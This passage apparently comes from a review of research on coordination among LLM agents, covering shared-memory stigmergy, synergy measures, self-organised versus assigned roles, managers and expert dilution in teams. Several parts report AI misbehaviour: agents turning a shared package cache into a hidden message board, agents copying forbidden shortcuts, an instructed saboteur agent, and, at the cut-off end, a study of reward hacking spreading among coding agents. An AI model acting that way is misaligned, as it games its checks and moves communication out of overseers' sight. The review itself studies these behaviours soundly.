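An agent learns about a change to a file only when it reads the file, and the file may change again right afterwards. Suppose two coders open the same version of the board file. The first saves a correction, and the second then erases it by saving its own version. Version-control tools can detect two edits to the same lines, but they are less likely to detect that one agent has renamed a function that another agent's new file still uses. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a system in which agents that find problems and agents that fix them also coordinate through shared records, but separate agents review every change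 before it becomes part of the product.

Old traces can mislead agents, just as old posts on a blackboard can. Ants have some protection because their scent trails evaporate. Similarly, in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents a shared text store whose contents gradually decayed. The agents remembered nothing between turns, so information lasted only if they kept rewriting it. They could also send messages, and they developed their own strategies for managing the store.

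### Sharing a store without knowing it

Agents can coordinate through shared memory without being told that other agents use it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared place to save values. The instructions described this place as part of each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

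Two of the four agents had problems they couldn't solve alone. In one trial, the answer was the product of the digit sums of two numbers, but each of these agents had only one of the numbers. The table shows what the two agents did.

| Step | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks in the store and finds it empty | Looks in the store and finds it empty |
| 2 | Saves its digit sum, 34, as `C_B` | Saves its digit sum, 39, as `C_A` |
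| 3 | Looks again and sees both names | Looks again and sees both names |
| 4 | Reads `C_A` and gets 39 | Reads `C_B` and gets 34 |
| 5 | Checks the list once more | Checks the list once more |
| 6 | Submits 1,326 | Submits 1,326 |

With OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 trials. When the researchers gave each agent a private store with the same instructions, the number fell to zero. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and got 47 and zero.

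The behaviour depended on an ordinary instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting". Agents read another agent's entry in all 50 trials with this instruction and in one trial without it. Both agents always checked the store at the start, when it was empty, but without the instruction they didn't check again after their partner had saved something. Designers who rely on stigmergy therefore have to consider when agents look as well as what they can see.

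Agents also have to save their results where others can find them. Google's gemini-3.7-flash never saved its half of the answer in 100 trials of the original experiment, so its partner found nothing. When the researchers put the missing values into the store themselves, the same model used them to solve all 50 problems.

Abrahamsson and colleagues began this work after the July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents. Those agents shared a cache for software packages, noticed traces of what others had downloaded, and came to use the cache as a message board. A designer who wants agents to work independently therefore has to separate their caches and folders as well as their chats.

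### Coordinating or merely acting alike?

Counting how often agents use each other's data can overstate how much they coordinate. In the second researcher's first version of the experiment, which used different wording, gpt-5-nano read values written by another agent in 17 of 50 trials. In most of these, two agents had saved their results under the same common name, such as `calc` or `temp`, and one later read the other's value by mistake. Only two trials included a read of an entry that the reader had not written to earlier, and no pair solved its problem.

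Agents can behave similarly without coordinating. If ten agents all raise their guesses after hearing that the last total was too low, each may be responding only to that feedback. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Riedl (2025) proposes a statistical test for distinguishing such groups from ones whose members complement each other.

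The test distinguishes redundant information from synergistic information. Information is redundant when either of two sources provides it alone, as with two thermometers in the same room. It is synergistic when only the two sources together provide it. For example, if a hallway lamp has a switch at each end and either switch can turn it on or off, you need to know the positions of both to work out whether the lamp is on.

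Redundancy among agents suggests that they are following the same signal or pursuing the same aim, while synergy suggests that the pattern lies in how their actions combine. Neither shows what the agents intend, and Riedl points out that synergy also occurs in very simple systems.

### The guessing game

Riedl had groups of agents guess whole numbers from 0 to 50 that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, see one another's guesses or find out the size of their group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

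Agents usually fail in this game if they all make the same guess. Suppose ten agents need their guesses to add up to 105. If they all guess 10, the total is 100, which is too low. If they all switch to 11, the total is 110, which is too high, and the group could alternate between these two totals forever. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the agents can reach 105 only if their guesses differ, for example if five guess 10 and five guess 11.

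One of Riedl's measures looks at pairs of agents. Let *I* stand for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ are two agents' current guesses and *T* is the pair of guesses they make next, then

*I*(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ; *T*) = *U*ᵢ + *U*ⱼ + *R* + *S*

*U*ᵢ and *U*ⱼ are the information that only one of the two guesses provides, *R* is the redundant information and *S* is the synergy.

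A second measure looks at the whole group. Let *V*ₜ be the difference between the group's total and the target in round *t*, and let *X*₁,ₜ to *X*ₙ,ₜ be the individual guesses. The score is

*I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − [*I*(*X*₁,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)]

The score is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. Agents that act alike lower the score because their guesses contain much the same information, which the formula subtracts once for every agent. A highly redundant group can therefore score below zero even if it also has some synergy.

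### Shuffling the guesses

Short games can produce a positive score by chance, so Riedl compared each result with scores from shuffled versions of the same game. There were two kinds of shuffle:

- Swapping the guesses among the agents within each round leaves the group's total unchanged but removes any consistent difference between agents. If the score falls, the pattern depended on who made which guess, which suggests stable roles.
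- Cutting the game into short blocks of rounds and rearranging them keeps each agent's guesses together within a block but breaks longer patterns over time. If the score falls, the pattern depended on how the agents' behaviour developed from round to round.

Riedl also compared the groups with simulated agents that guessed the midpoint of the remaining range and ignored one another. These agents usually solved the game only when the target was divisible by the group size.

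### Personas and thinking about others

The main experiment used 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, divided equally among three sets of instructions. The first contained only the game and advice to guess the midpoint. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust to complement them.

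Riedl found signs of synergy under all three sets of instructions, but the evidence is stronger for the groups taken together than for individual groups. The whole-group measure was statistically significant in about 3.5% of groups, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The combined result across groups was highly significant, which can happen when a few groups have extreme scores. The pairwise measure was significant in 32% of groups.

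Personas made the agents differ more consistently, and the instruction to think about others increased these differences. The guesses of three agents together clearly helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. Which personas a group had and how varied they were didn't matter. Different descriptions seem to have been enough to stop the agents from behaving identically, much as a tie-break does when two agents announce the same task.

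The conclusion, however, depends partly on how one measures synergy. On the pairwise test, groups told to think about others showed synergy less often than groups given only the basic instructions (18% against 37%). On a stricter version that controlled for agents simply following the feedback, only the groups told to think about others passed.

Better coordination scores also didn't clearly lead to more wins. GPT-4.1's success rate did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Riedl repeated the game with four other models, which solved it this often:

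| Model | Basic instructions | With personas | With personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

All four models did better with personas than without, but also telling agents to think about the others helped only Llama 3.1 70B, and only slightly. With GPT-4.1, groups with more of both synergy and redundancy were more likely to win, but neither predicted success by itself. This fits the game, in which agents have to aim for the same total while making different guesses.

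Thinking about others also caused a new kind of failure. Some Qwen3 agents learned that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, then kept repeating the same reasoning because they couldn't decide how much the others' guesses explained the feedback. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once.

The third set of instructions asked agents to consider each other's roles and complement the group. The experiment therefore shows that a designer can encourage coordination without assigning the roles, but not that agents would coordinate this way unprompted. Riedl never tested the instruction without personas, so its separate effect is unknown.

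### Identical agents that built things together

Another way to tell a group from a collection of individuals is to compare it with the same kind of agents working in isolation. Pal, Wang and Buehler did this in SwarmWorld, a simulated world introduced in their August 2026 preprint. Hundreds of agents started out identical, with no assigned roles, according to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026). They could see only their own surroundings, where they built devices from materials and wrote the programs that controlled those devices.

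The simulator, not the agents, determined whether a device worked. It removed the agents and then exposed the devices to disturbances their builders had not encountered.

The agents gradually took on different kinds of work, and the researchers could distinguish explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. Agents changed roles as the group's technology matured. They built devices together and reused control programs that others had written. Most reuse began when an agent came across an existing device, not when another agent told it about one, so the agents shared their work mainly through the devices.

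Groups that shared a world developed a wider and more resilient range of devices than isolated agents did, even when the researchers took the best results from many isolated attempts. Isolated agents remained competitive on the single strongest device, however. Sharing may therefore help more when a project needs many different parts that keep working than when it needs one excellent solution.

That advantage may not carry over to other tasks. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) studied agents that could spend their tokens learning skills from one another or working alone. The agents built on each other's skills, but as a population they performed no better than independent learners using the same number of tokens.

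## Do self-organised teams beat teams with assigned structure?

The largest experiment comparing assigned roles with roles that agents choose themselves is Dochkina's *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (March 2026), with more than 25,000 task runs, eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. In the best teams, the agents chose their own roles but worked in a fixed order, and each could read what the earlier ones had produced. Teams with more freedom than this did worse than teams with a central planner, so the title overstates the results.

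### Four protocols

Suppose eight agents have to plan a company's response to a data leak. Under the Coordinator protocol, one agent decides which roles the job needs and assigns them to the others, and they all work in parallel. Under the Sequential protocol, the agents take turns in an order set by the designer. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or sits the task out. If the first agent has covered the legal issues and the second has investigated the leak, the third can see that someone still needs to write to customers.

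The other two protocols let the agents decide more. In Broadcast, they all announce their intentions before making a final choice. In Shared, they choose at the same time, and each can consult a record of the roles agents took on earlier tasks. That record might show that the third agent often handles budgets, but this doesn't help much if the current task needs a letter to customers.

| Protocol | Who decides the roles | What an agent knows about the others' work | Model calls for 8 agents | Pilot score |
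|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everyone | What the coordinator's plan tells it | 9 | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent, when its turn comes | The finished work of all earlier agents | 8 | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after a round of announcements | What the others intend to do | 16 | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent, all at once | Which roles agents took on past tasks | 8 | 0.503 |

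The counts assume one call per plan, announcement or contribution and treat the coordinator as an extra agent. More calls did not bring better scores. Sequential and Shared need the same number of calls, but Sequential came first in the pilot and Shared came last. Broadcast needs twice as many and scored only slightly higher than Shared.

The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost, however, because later agents in a Sequential team have more to read. If each agent reads everything written before its turn, a team of *n* agents reads *n*(*n* − 1)/2 contributions in total, which is 28 for eight agents and 120 for sixteen.

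Sequential is also slow. Sixteen agents need sixteen consecutive turns, while a coordinator and its workers need two stages however many workers there are. Dochkina suggests splitting the agents into small groups whose members work in parallel, with each group reading what the previous groups produced. Sixteen agents in groups of four would then finish in four stages, though members of the same group could again duplicate each other's work.

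### What the larger experiments found

Dochkina used synthetic tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest stayed within a single field, harder ones had several phases, and the hardest were adversarial. A model judge graded the results on criteria such as completeness and how easily someone could act on them, and Dochkina combined the grades into one quality score with a maximum of about 1.

With 16 agents on the multi-phase tasks, Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767. Sequential's score was 14% higher, close to its 13% lead in the pilot. That score came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did slightly better than DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829) and GLM-5 (0.800) under the same protocol.

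Agents in teams of eight invented 5,006 different role names during the experiment, and in teams of 64, more than half of the names appeared only once. Dochkina concludes that an agent can take up a role for one task and then drop it, since a model needs no retraining to switch from architect to analyst. But a new name doesn't always mean a new kind of work. An agent may do the same job as a "risk analyst" on one task and a "risk assessment specialist" on the next.

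In one Sequential experiment, 60 agents contributed nothing, 38 of them by their own choice. Under Coordinator, 60 agents also contributed nothing, all because the coordinator had left them out. Dochkina links voluntary withdrawal to higher quality, but the evidence is the same difference in scores between the two protocols, 0.875 for Sequential and 0.767 for Coordinator. It can't show whether withdrawing helped or Sequential did better for another reason.

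Quality did not differ significantly between teams of 64 and 256 agents (*p* = 0.61), but the cost rose 4.6-fold. Dochkina presents this both as evidence that large teams keep their quality and as a reason to spend money on better models instead of more agents, and the second interpretation is more useful to someone paying for the system.

In another experiment, Dochkina disturbed networks of 32 agents by removing a random agent, removing a central "hub" agent or replacing the model behind a quarter of the agents. Quality recovered within one round each time. The first two tests were mild because every agent was connected to every other, so there was no real hub and removing one agent left the other 31 connected.

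### Was it freedom or information?

Unlike Coordinator's agents, Sequential's agents choose their own roles and can read finished work before they start. Sorting the pilot scores by these two features shows which comparison is missing.

| | Agents read finished work | Agents don't read finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose their roles | Sequential: 0.724 | Broadcast: 0.510; Shared: 0.503 |
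| One agent assigns the roles | No score | Coordinator: 0.640 |

In the right-hand column, where agents don't read finished work, the central planner scored about 25% higher than both groups of agents that chose for themselves. In the top row, where all the agents choose their own roles, reading finished work raised the score by more than 40%. The pilot therefore supports showing agents each other's work more than it supports removing the planner.

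The empty cell, which would interest a designer most, is a team in which one agent assigns the roles and the others then work in sequence. If the two advantages added up, this team would score about 0.86, well above Sequential. But they may overlap, because a plan and a view of finished work both prevent duplication. A poor plan could also stop a later agent from filling a gap it has noticed. Only an experiment can settle this, and adding one would be inexpensive.

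MetaGPT works much like the missing team, except that its designer, rather than an agent, assigns the roles. Its engineer reads the finished requirements and design before writing code. A designer could therefore copy the most useful feature of Sequential without giving up assigned roles.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes the benefit of more computation, which helps a team make better use of the facts it has, from that of access to more sources, which changes what the team can decide. A report passed between agents can omit a fact the next agent needs. If a specialist reports only that one supplier is unavailable, the planner can't work out whether another is available, however long it reasons. In a Sequential team, later agents can read the earlier work itself, so they depend less on such reports.

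### A small test of role choice

Dochkina also tested assigned roles more directly. Teams of eight worked under a free-form protocol, once with fixed roles and once with roles they chose themselves.

| Model | Fixed roles | Self-chosen roles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.594 | +3.5% |
| GLM-5 | 0.574 | 0.519 | −9.6% |

Choosing roles raised Claude's score by 0.02 points and lowered the other model's by almost three times as much. Claude's gain is far smaller than the gap between Sequential and Coordinator, and Dochkina reports it without a significance test. If these two results are typical, freedom to choose roles accounts for little of Sequential's lead.

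Dochkina concludes instead that self-organisation works only above a capability threshold. A model must judge its own competence, reason through several steps and follow the protocol precisely. Models that can't do this perform better with fixed roles. This is plausible, because an agent that overrates its competence will volunteer for work it does badly, and a designer who assigns the roles can prevent that.

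Two models are too few to locate a threshold, and other results in the same study don't fit it well. When Dochkina compared Sequential with Coordinator on three models, Sequential won even with GLM-5, which supposedly needs rigid structure. GLM-5 did better choosing its own role in a sequence than receiving one from a planner. On the hardest tasks, GLM-5 scored 0.579 under Sequential, close to Claude's 0.594, and DeepSeek scored 0.629. Whether agents can manage without assigned roles may depend as much on the protocol as on the model.

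The evidence on self-assessment is mixed too. Claude withdrew from 8.6% of its chances to contribute and GLM-5 from 0.8%, which Dochkina takes as a sign that Claude is better at assessing its own limits. But Dochkina also writes that models below the threshold withdraw too often and leave parts of the task undone. If weak models can withdraw either too rarely or too often, we can't identify them by their withdrawal rate. A more informative test would check whether agents withdrew from the tasks they would have done badly.

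A different kind of self-organisation seems to help weak models most. *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tastan et al., 2026) describes a method in which the agents that contribute most send information to the others, along one-way links that never form a loop. It needs no extra training, and the largest gains came with weak models, where earlier methods failed. The method builds the network, so a weak agent doesn't have to judge its own competence or negotiate a role. If there is a capability threshold, it probably applies to particular decisions that designers leave to agents rather than to self-organisation as a whole.

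### What the "44%" means

Dochkina writes that the choice of protocol explains 44% of the variation in quality, while the choice of model explains about 14%. In statistics, a share of variation explained measures how much of the spread in all the scores goes along with one factor. The 44% is something simpler, the gap between the best and worst protocols in the pilot:

0.724 / 0.503 ≈ 1.44

Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared and 13% higher than Coordinator, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which two protocols a researcher compares. Adding one terrible protocol to the experiment would push the gap between the best and worst scores above 44%, even if the other protocols stayed the same.

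One can estimate the real share of variation for this pair from Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Dochkina reports a *d* of 1.86. For two groups of equal size, the share of variation explained is

*d*² / (*d*² + 4) = 3.46 / 7.46 ≈ 46%

The result is close to 44% only by coincidence. It applies only to comparing the best protocol with the worst, so it doesn't show how much of the variation the choice among all four protocols would explain.

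The 14% for models is also a gap between two scores. It matches the free-form test, where Claude scored 0.594 and GLM-5 scored 0.519. Claude's lead over GLM-5 was only 9% under Sequential with 16 agents on the multi-phase tasks, and elsewhere in the study Dochkina reports a 174% spread between models. Whether the protocol or the model appears to matter more therefore depends on which models and protocols are compared.

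### Missing baselines and an uncertain judge

Dochkina's smallest team had four agents, and the study has no single-agent baseline. It can therefore rank ways of organising a team but can't show whether any team did better than one agent working alone. In a Sequential team, each new agent reads the earlier work and improves or extends it, and a single agent could do much the same by working on its own draft for as many turns. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with single agents on equal computing budgets.

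Easy tasks couldn't have revealed much difference between protocols, because scores on them were already near the maximum. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average score was 0.986 on the easiest level and 0.992 on the next, but 0.614 on the hardest. The judge gave the hardest-level answers an average of 1.66 out of 4 for completeness, so even the better teams left out much of what the task required.

Scores from different parts of the study aren't comparable, because Dochkina changed the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 partway through. This may be why GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model, averaged 0.948 on the multi-phase tasks while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.875 on tasks of the same level. Team sizes also differed. The comparisons between protocols are more reliable, because each comparison used a single judge.

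A judge biased towards long answers could still favour Sequential. Agents that have read all the earlier work can keep adding to it, and the result may look more thorough than separate parts collected by a coordinator. With DeepSeek, the coordinator used an average of only 8.5 of the 16 agents, and its team produced 0.026 points of quality per thousand tokens, against 0.018 for the Sequential team. A company with a limited budget might reasonably prefer the coordinator, even if its answers were somewhat worse.

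### Dochkina's answers

Dochkina argues that a little imposed structure makes self-organisation work better than either full control or full autonomy, and calls this the endogeneity paradox. Dochkina takes the poor result for Shared as evidence that agents need boundaries, and attributes the strength of Sequential to combining one fixed rule, the order of turns, with freedom to choose roles. On this view, people should set the mission and values, and agents should settle the details of how they work.

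Dochkina also considers the role of information, comparing Sequential to a sports draft, in which each club sees the earlier picks before choosing a player and can fill the gaps in its own team. Agents in a Broadcast team know only each other's intentions, which may change, and a coordinator's team depends on one agent's judgement. This is a good explanation of why Sequential won, but it makes the case for assigned roles harder to dismiss, because an agent with an assigned role can read earlier work just as easily.

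Dochkina's evidence is stronger on whether the result could be due to chance. Sequential beat Coordinator with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, each time with a *p*-value below 0.001. The study did not formally correct for its many comparisons, but Dochkina points out that these results would pass the stricter limit of 0.0025 needed for 20 tests. Sequential's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance or limited to one model. However, the two setups differed in what the agents could read, and this difference was the same in all three comparisons, so they can't show whether the lead came from the agents' information or their freedom.

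Dochkina also acknowledges that model judges may reward wordy answers, that the tasks are synthetic and that some models completed fewer tasks because their providers limited requests. The paper names a human evaluation of 50 to 100 tasks as a priority, followed by tests on real business work such as regulatory analysis. Dochkina planned to release the code and data only after a journal or conference accepted the paper, which makes the results harder to check until then.

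### Does removing the manager help?

The laptop-report experiment by Agachan and colleagues tested the effect of removing hierarchy, not of removing assigned roles. Both teams had assigned roles and differed only in the manager's power to demand a revision. The flat team's better scores are therefore no evidence for letting agents choose their roles.

The experiment is most useful for showing how a manager can do harm. Agachan and colleagues kept every draft, so they could compare the writer's first version, before any intervention, with the flat team's report on the same laptop. The two were similar in length, vocabulary and use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". After a revision, the writer hedged more. Final reports from the team with the powerful manager contained 5.0 hedging words per thousand words, compared with 3.3 in the flat team's.

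The writer seldom reconsidered its argument. A typical revised draft kept 88% of the previous text, softened some claims and added qualifications. The judges considered this padding and marked it down, mainly on conciseness, although the two teams' reports were almost equally long.

In the 11 of the 43 runs where the manager demanded no revisions, its team scored slightly but not significantly higher than the flat team. Clarity was about 0.14 points lower for each revision the manager ordered. The revisions may not have caused all of this difference, because managers probably sent back weaker reports more often. The figure also drops to 0.07 without three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision and was refused. The comparison between successive drafts is more convincing, since the same agent wrote both versions about the same laptop.

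More hedging isn't always worse, since a report based on a handful of customer reviews should perhaps contain the word "may". Counting such words can't distinguish honest doubt from evasion. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written them, but their choices did little to show which team's reports were better. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 choices that weren't ties, but one person clearly leaned towards the flat team and the other towards the team with the manager.

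The manager also had few factual errors to catch, since every specification in the laptop's listing was correct in 85 of the 86 reports. Agachan and colleagues suggest that this may explain why studies disagree about hierarchy. *OrgAgent* found an advantage for layered teams on reading and question-answering tests, where an agent can easily check a short answer. A manager of an open-ended report can often give only an opinion. Agachan and colleagues therefore recommend revising a report when it fails a check or lacks a section, but not on the basis of a manager's general view of its quality.

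### Holding the information constant

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) tries to compare team structures while keeping the information available to each team the same. Every team used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, prompt template and limit on the length of each reply. The total number of tokens could vary because some structures need more reading than others.

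The task was to estimate the probability of events on Polymarket, a website where people bet on the future. All 100 questions had been settled after the model's training data ended, and web search was off, so no team could look up the answer. No model judge was needed either, because each event either happened or didn't. If a team gives an event the probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty for that question is

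(*p* − *o*)²

The average penalty is the Brier score. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

| Structure | Brier score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Three independent agents, averaged | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with three specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
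| Agents that criticise each other's forecasts | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Agents that continue until they nearly agree | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

The sequence came first again, but this time its roles were assigned in advance, so a sequence can do well even when its members don't choose their roles. Its lead over the orchestrator was only 0.009, too small to rule out chance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that they would need roughly 2,000 questions or more to detect a difference this small.

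The sequence's lead also came entirely from the 16 economics questions, on which it scored 0.120 and the orchestrator scored 0.205. The orchestrator was slightly ahead on the other 84 taken together. A sequence may suit economics questions, which often involve several steps of numerical reasoning, but 16 questions are too few to establish that.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had expected the orchestrator to give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events it rated at 70% would happen about 70% of the time. They thought a final check by one agent would correct the specialists' errors. But the orchestrator's calibration error was 0.025, almost twice the sequence's 0.013. These figures are imprecise because there were so few questions. The researchers suspect the orchestrator's uncertainty about the specialists' answers made its forecasts worse.

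Three agents that did not communicate with each other did about as well as either of these teams, at less than a third of the cost. This weakens the case for both self-organised and assigned structure. Each agent can attempt the whole of a forecasting question, so averaging their separate answers may make a division of labour unnecessary. That wouldn't work for writing a computer game, because there is no way to average three programs.

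### Five teams build a city

Mala compared forms of organisation on a more creative task. Five teams of four agents each designed a city on a ten-by-ten grid. The teams had the same model, tools and token budget but different structures: collaborative, competitive, hierarchical, meritocratic and self-organised. The self-organised team first designed its own structure through proposals and votes.

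The teams' quality scores ranged from 70.9 to 79.4, and the self-organised team had the highest score and the clearest specialisation. It had only two merge conflicts (incompatible changes by agents to the same part of the work), while the competitive team had 31.

Mala calls the results unambiguous, but the abstract describes one city per structure and mentions no repeat runs. If all five structures were equally good, the self-organised team would still come first one time in five. Language models can also produce quite different cities from the same instructions, so a second run might have changed the order. Without repeats, we can't tell whether the 8.5-point difference is larger than the normal variation between runs.

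*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two ways of letting agents learn about each other's failures on a customer-service test for an online shop. Neither had a detectable effect compared with no coordination, and only 8 to 17 pairs of runs were informative. Score differences between teams can easily mislead, so the paper recommends first measuring how much scores vary by chance, for example by running the same team several times, and then checking whether a new structure improves scores by more than that.

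The number of messages in Mala's experiment ranged from 14 to 81 and showed no correlation with quality. But with only five teams, the experiment could have missed even a fairly close relationship between the two, because a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect, to be statistically significant.

The difference in merge conflicts, 2 against 31, is easier to believe because it is large and has an obvious explanation. Agents that compete for the same squares will often try to change them at the same time. One team voted to abandon its assigned competitive structure after finding that it didn't work. Because that team changed its organisation partway through, its final score makes the comparison between structures less clean, but the vote is useful evidence about competition on a shared grid.

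Self-organised teams in this experiment can still have structure. A team that votes on its own organisation may well elect a leader, assign roles and follow them as strictly as a team whose designer chose them. *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024) gives examples of such structures from agents with simulated bodies. One model reviewed how the team had worked, and the system used its criticism to propose a new structure. The proposals included a chain, a team with two leaders and a team whose leader changed during the task.

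These teams worked more efficiently than teams with a fixed GPT-4 leader. In another test, with three GPT-3.5 agents, the new structure also improved efficiency, but the agents communicated slightly more. That result is weak because it is statistically significant only if one assumes beforehand that the new structure can't make things worse. Neither test compared the structures with a single agent. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* sets a tougher standard for self-organising teams, which is to do at least as well as their best member would alone.

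## What goes wrong when agents talk freely, and does a leader help?

Teams of agents that talk freely often do worse than their best member would alone, because they average their opinions instead of following the member who knows most. Such teams are hard to justify, since they also cost more. The agents also copy each other's shortcuts, including forbidden ones. Appointing a leader, the classic remedy, has helped little in most experiments, except where the group was doing badly without one.

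### One expert among four

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* used three exercises from research on human teams. In the first, a crew has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by value for survival, with NASA's ranking as the answer key. The second is similar but starts with a fire on a yacht. In the third, the team ranks four candidates for student president, and the information given to every member suggests the wrong order.

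The researchers created an expert by giving one of four agents the relevant information, such as NASA's reasons for its ranking. Each agent first answered alone. The agents then talked for four rounds, without assigned roles, and a majority vote decided the team's answer. In some runs, the researchers told the team which agent was the expert and instructed it to start from the expert's ranking.

The error score counts how many places each item is from its correct position, so an item in third place that belongs in first adds two.

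| Average error (lower is better) | Expert alone | Team that doesn't know the expert | Team that knows the expert | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Knowing who the expert was made almost no difference in the two survival exercises. It helped in the election, but the team's error was still much larger than the expert's. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, according to psychological research the study cites.

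In the last column, four agents that all had the expert's information did about as well as one expert alone, so conversation itself didn't make the answers worse. Answers got worse when less informed members had an equal say.

### How large is the loss?

These exercises used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study also tested teams of different models, some as strong as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. In these tests the expertise came from the models' own training, so the best agent varied from question to question.

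| Correct answers (%) | Best single model | Team | Team that knows who is best on each question | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

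The study's best-known result is a loss of up to 41.1%. If *T* is the team's accuracy and *U* is the figure in the last column, the loss is

(*U* − *T*) / *U*

For Humanity's Last Exam, the loss is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41.1%. This figure comes from teams that didn't know who the expert was, although the paper's abstract says losses of this size occur "even when explicitly told who the expert is". Teams that did know lost 24% on the same questions.

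The last column is also a demanding standard, because it assumes that someone can always pick out the right answer. The ordinary teams scored at most two points below the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. The best model on the MATH-500 team worked with three weaker ones, two of which solved fewer than 40% of the problems alone.

Teams that were told which agent was best on each question beat the best single model on four benchmarks, but the researchers used the answer key to identify that agent. Submitting that agent's answer without discussion would have achieved the scores in the last column, which are higher than the teams' scores, so even these teams lost correct answers through discussion.

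### Splitting the difference

To find out why, the researchers had a model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label what agents did in conversations where every agent knew who the expert was. In one Moon conversation, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

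Compromises of this kind correlated with larger losses relative to the expert (0.55 for the Moon exercise and 0.69 for the election), while deferring to the expert correlated with smaller losses (−0.44 and −0.68). The yacht exercise showed the same pattern, but not clearly enough to rule out chance. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the losses, since an expert who argues badly might lead to both.

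Averaging would also explain why larger teams did worse relative to their expert. Suppose the expert puts an item in 14th place and everyone else puts it in 6th. The average is 8th place in a team of four and 7th in a team of eight.

An automatic search for a better prompt reduced the team's error in the Moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8, but the winning prompt instructed agents to copy the expert exactly, which made the discussion pointless. The expert alone still did better, with an error of 13.6.

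The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, though they didn't test models without that training. The voting rule probably contributes too, because an expert with one vote in four can't win the vote unless other agents change their minds. A designer who knows which agent is the expert could let that agent write the final answer.

Discussion works better when agents can recognise a correct argument. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested teams that had learned in advance how to organise their conversations. These teams averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, compared with 48.8% for their strongest member. Across eight benchmarks, the gain tended to be larger where correct reasoning was easier to tell from incorrect reasoning (a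 rank correlation of 0.90).

One advantage of compromise is that it limits the damage a bad member can do. In another version of the survival exercises, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The results hardly got worse. None of these teams had both an expert and a saboteur, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents can follow an expert while resisting a saboteur. A team told to copy a named expert would presumably lose this protection if someone named the wrong agent.

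### When a teammate cheats

Although averaging dilutes a bad opinion, it can't stop agents from copying a bad method. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among programming agents. Vaid preregistered the 17 experiments, recording their design and predictions before running them. They covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

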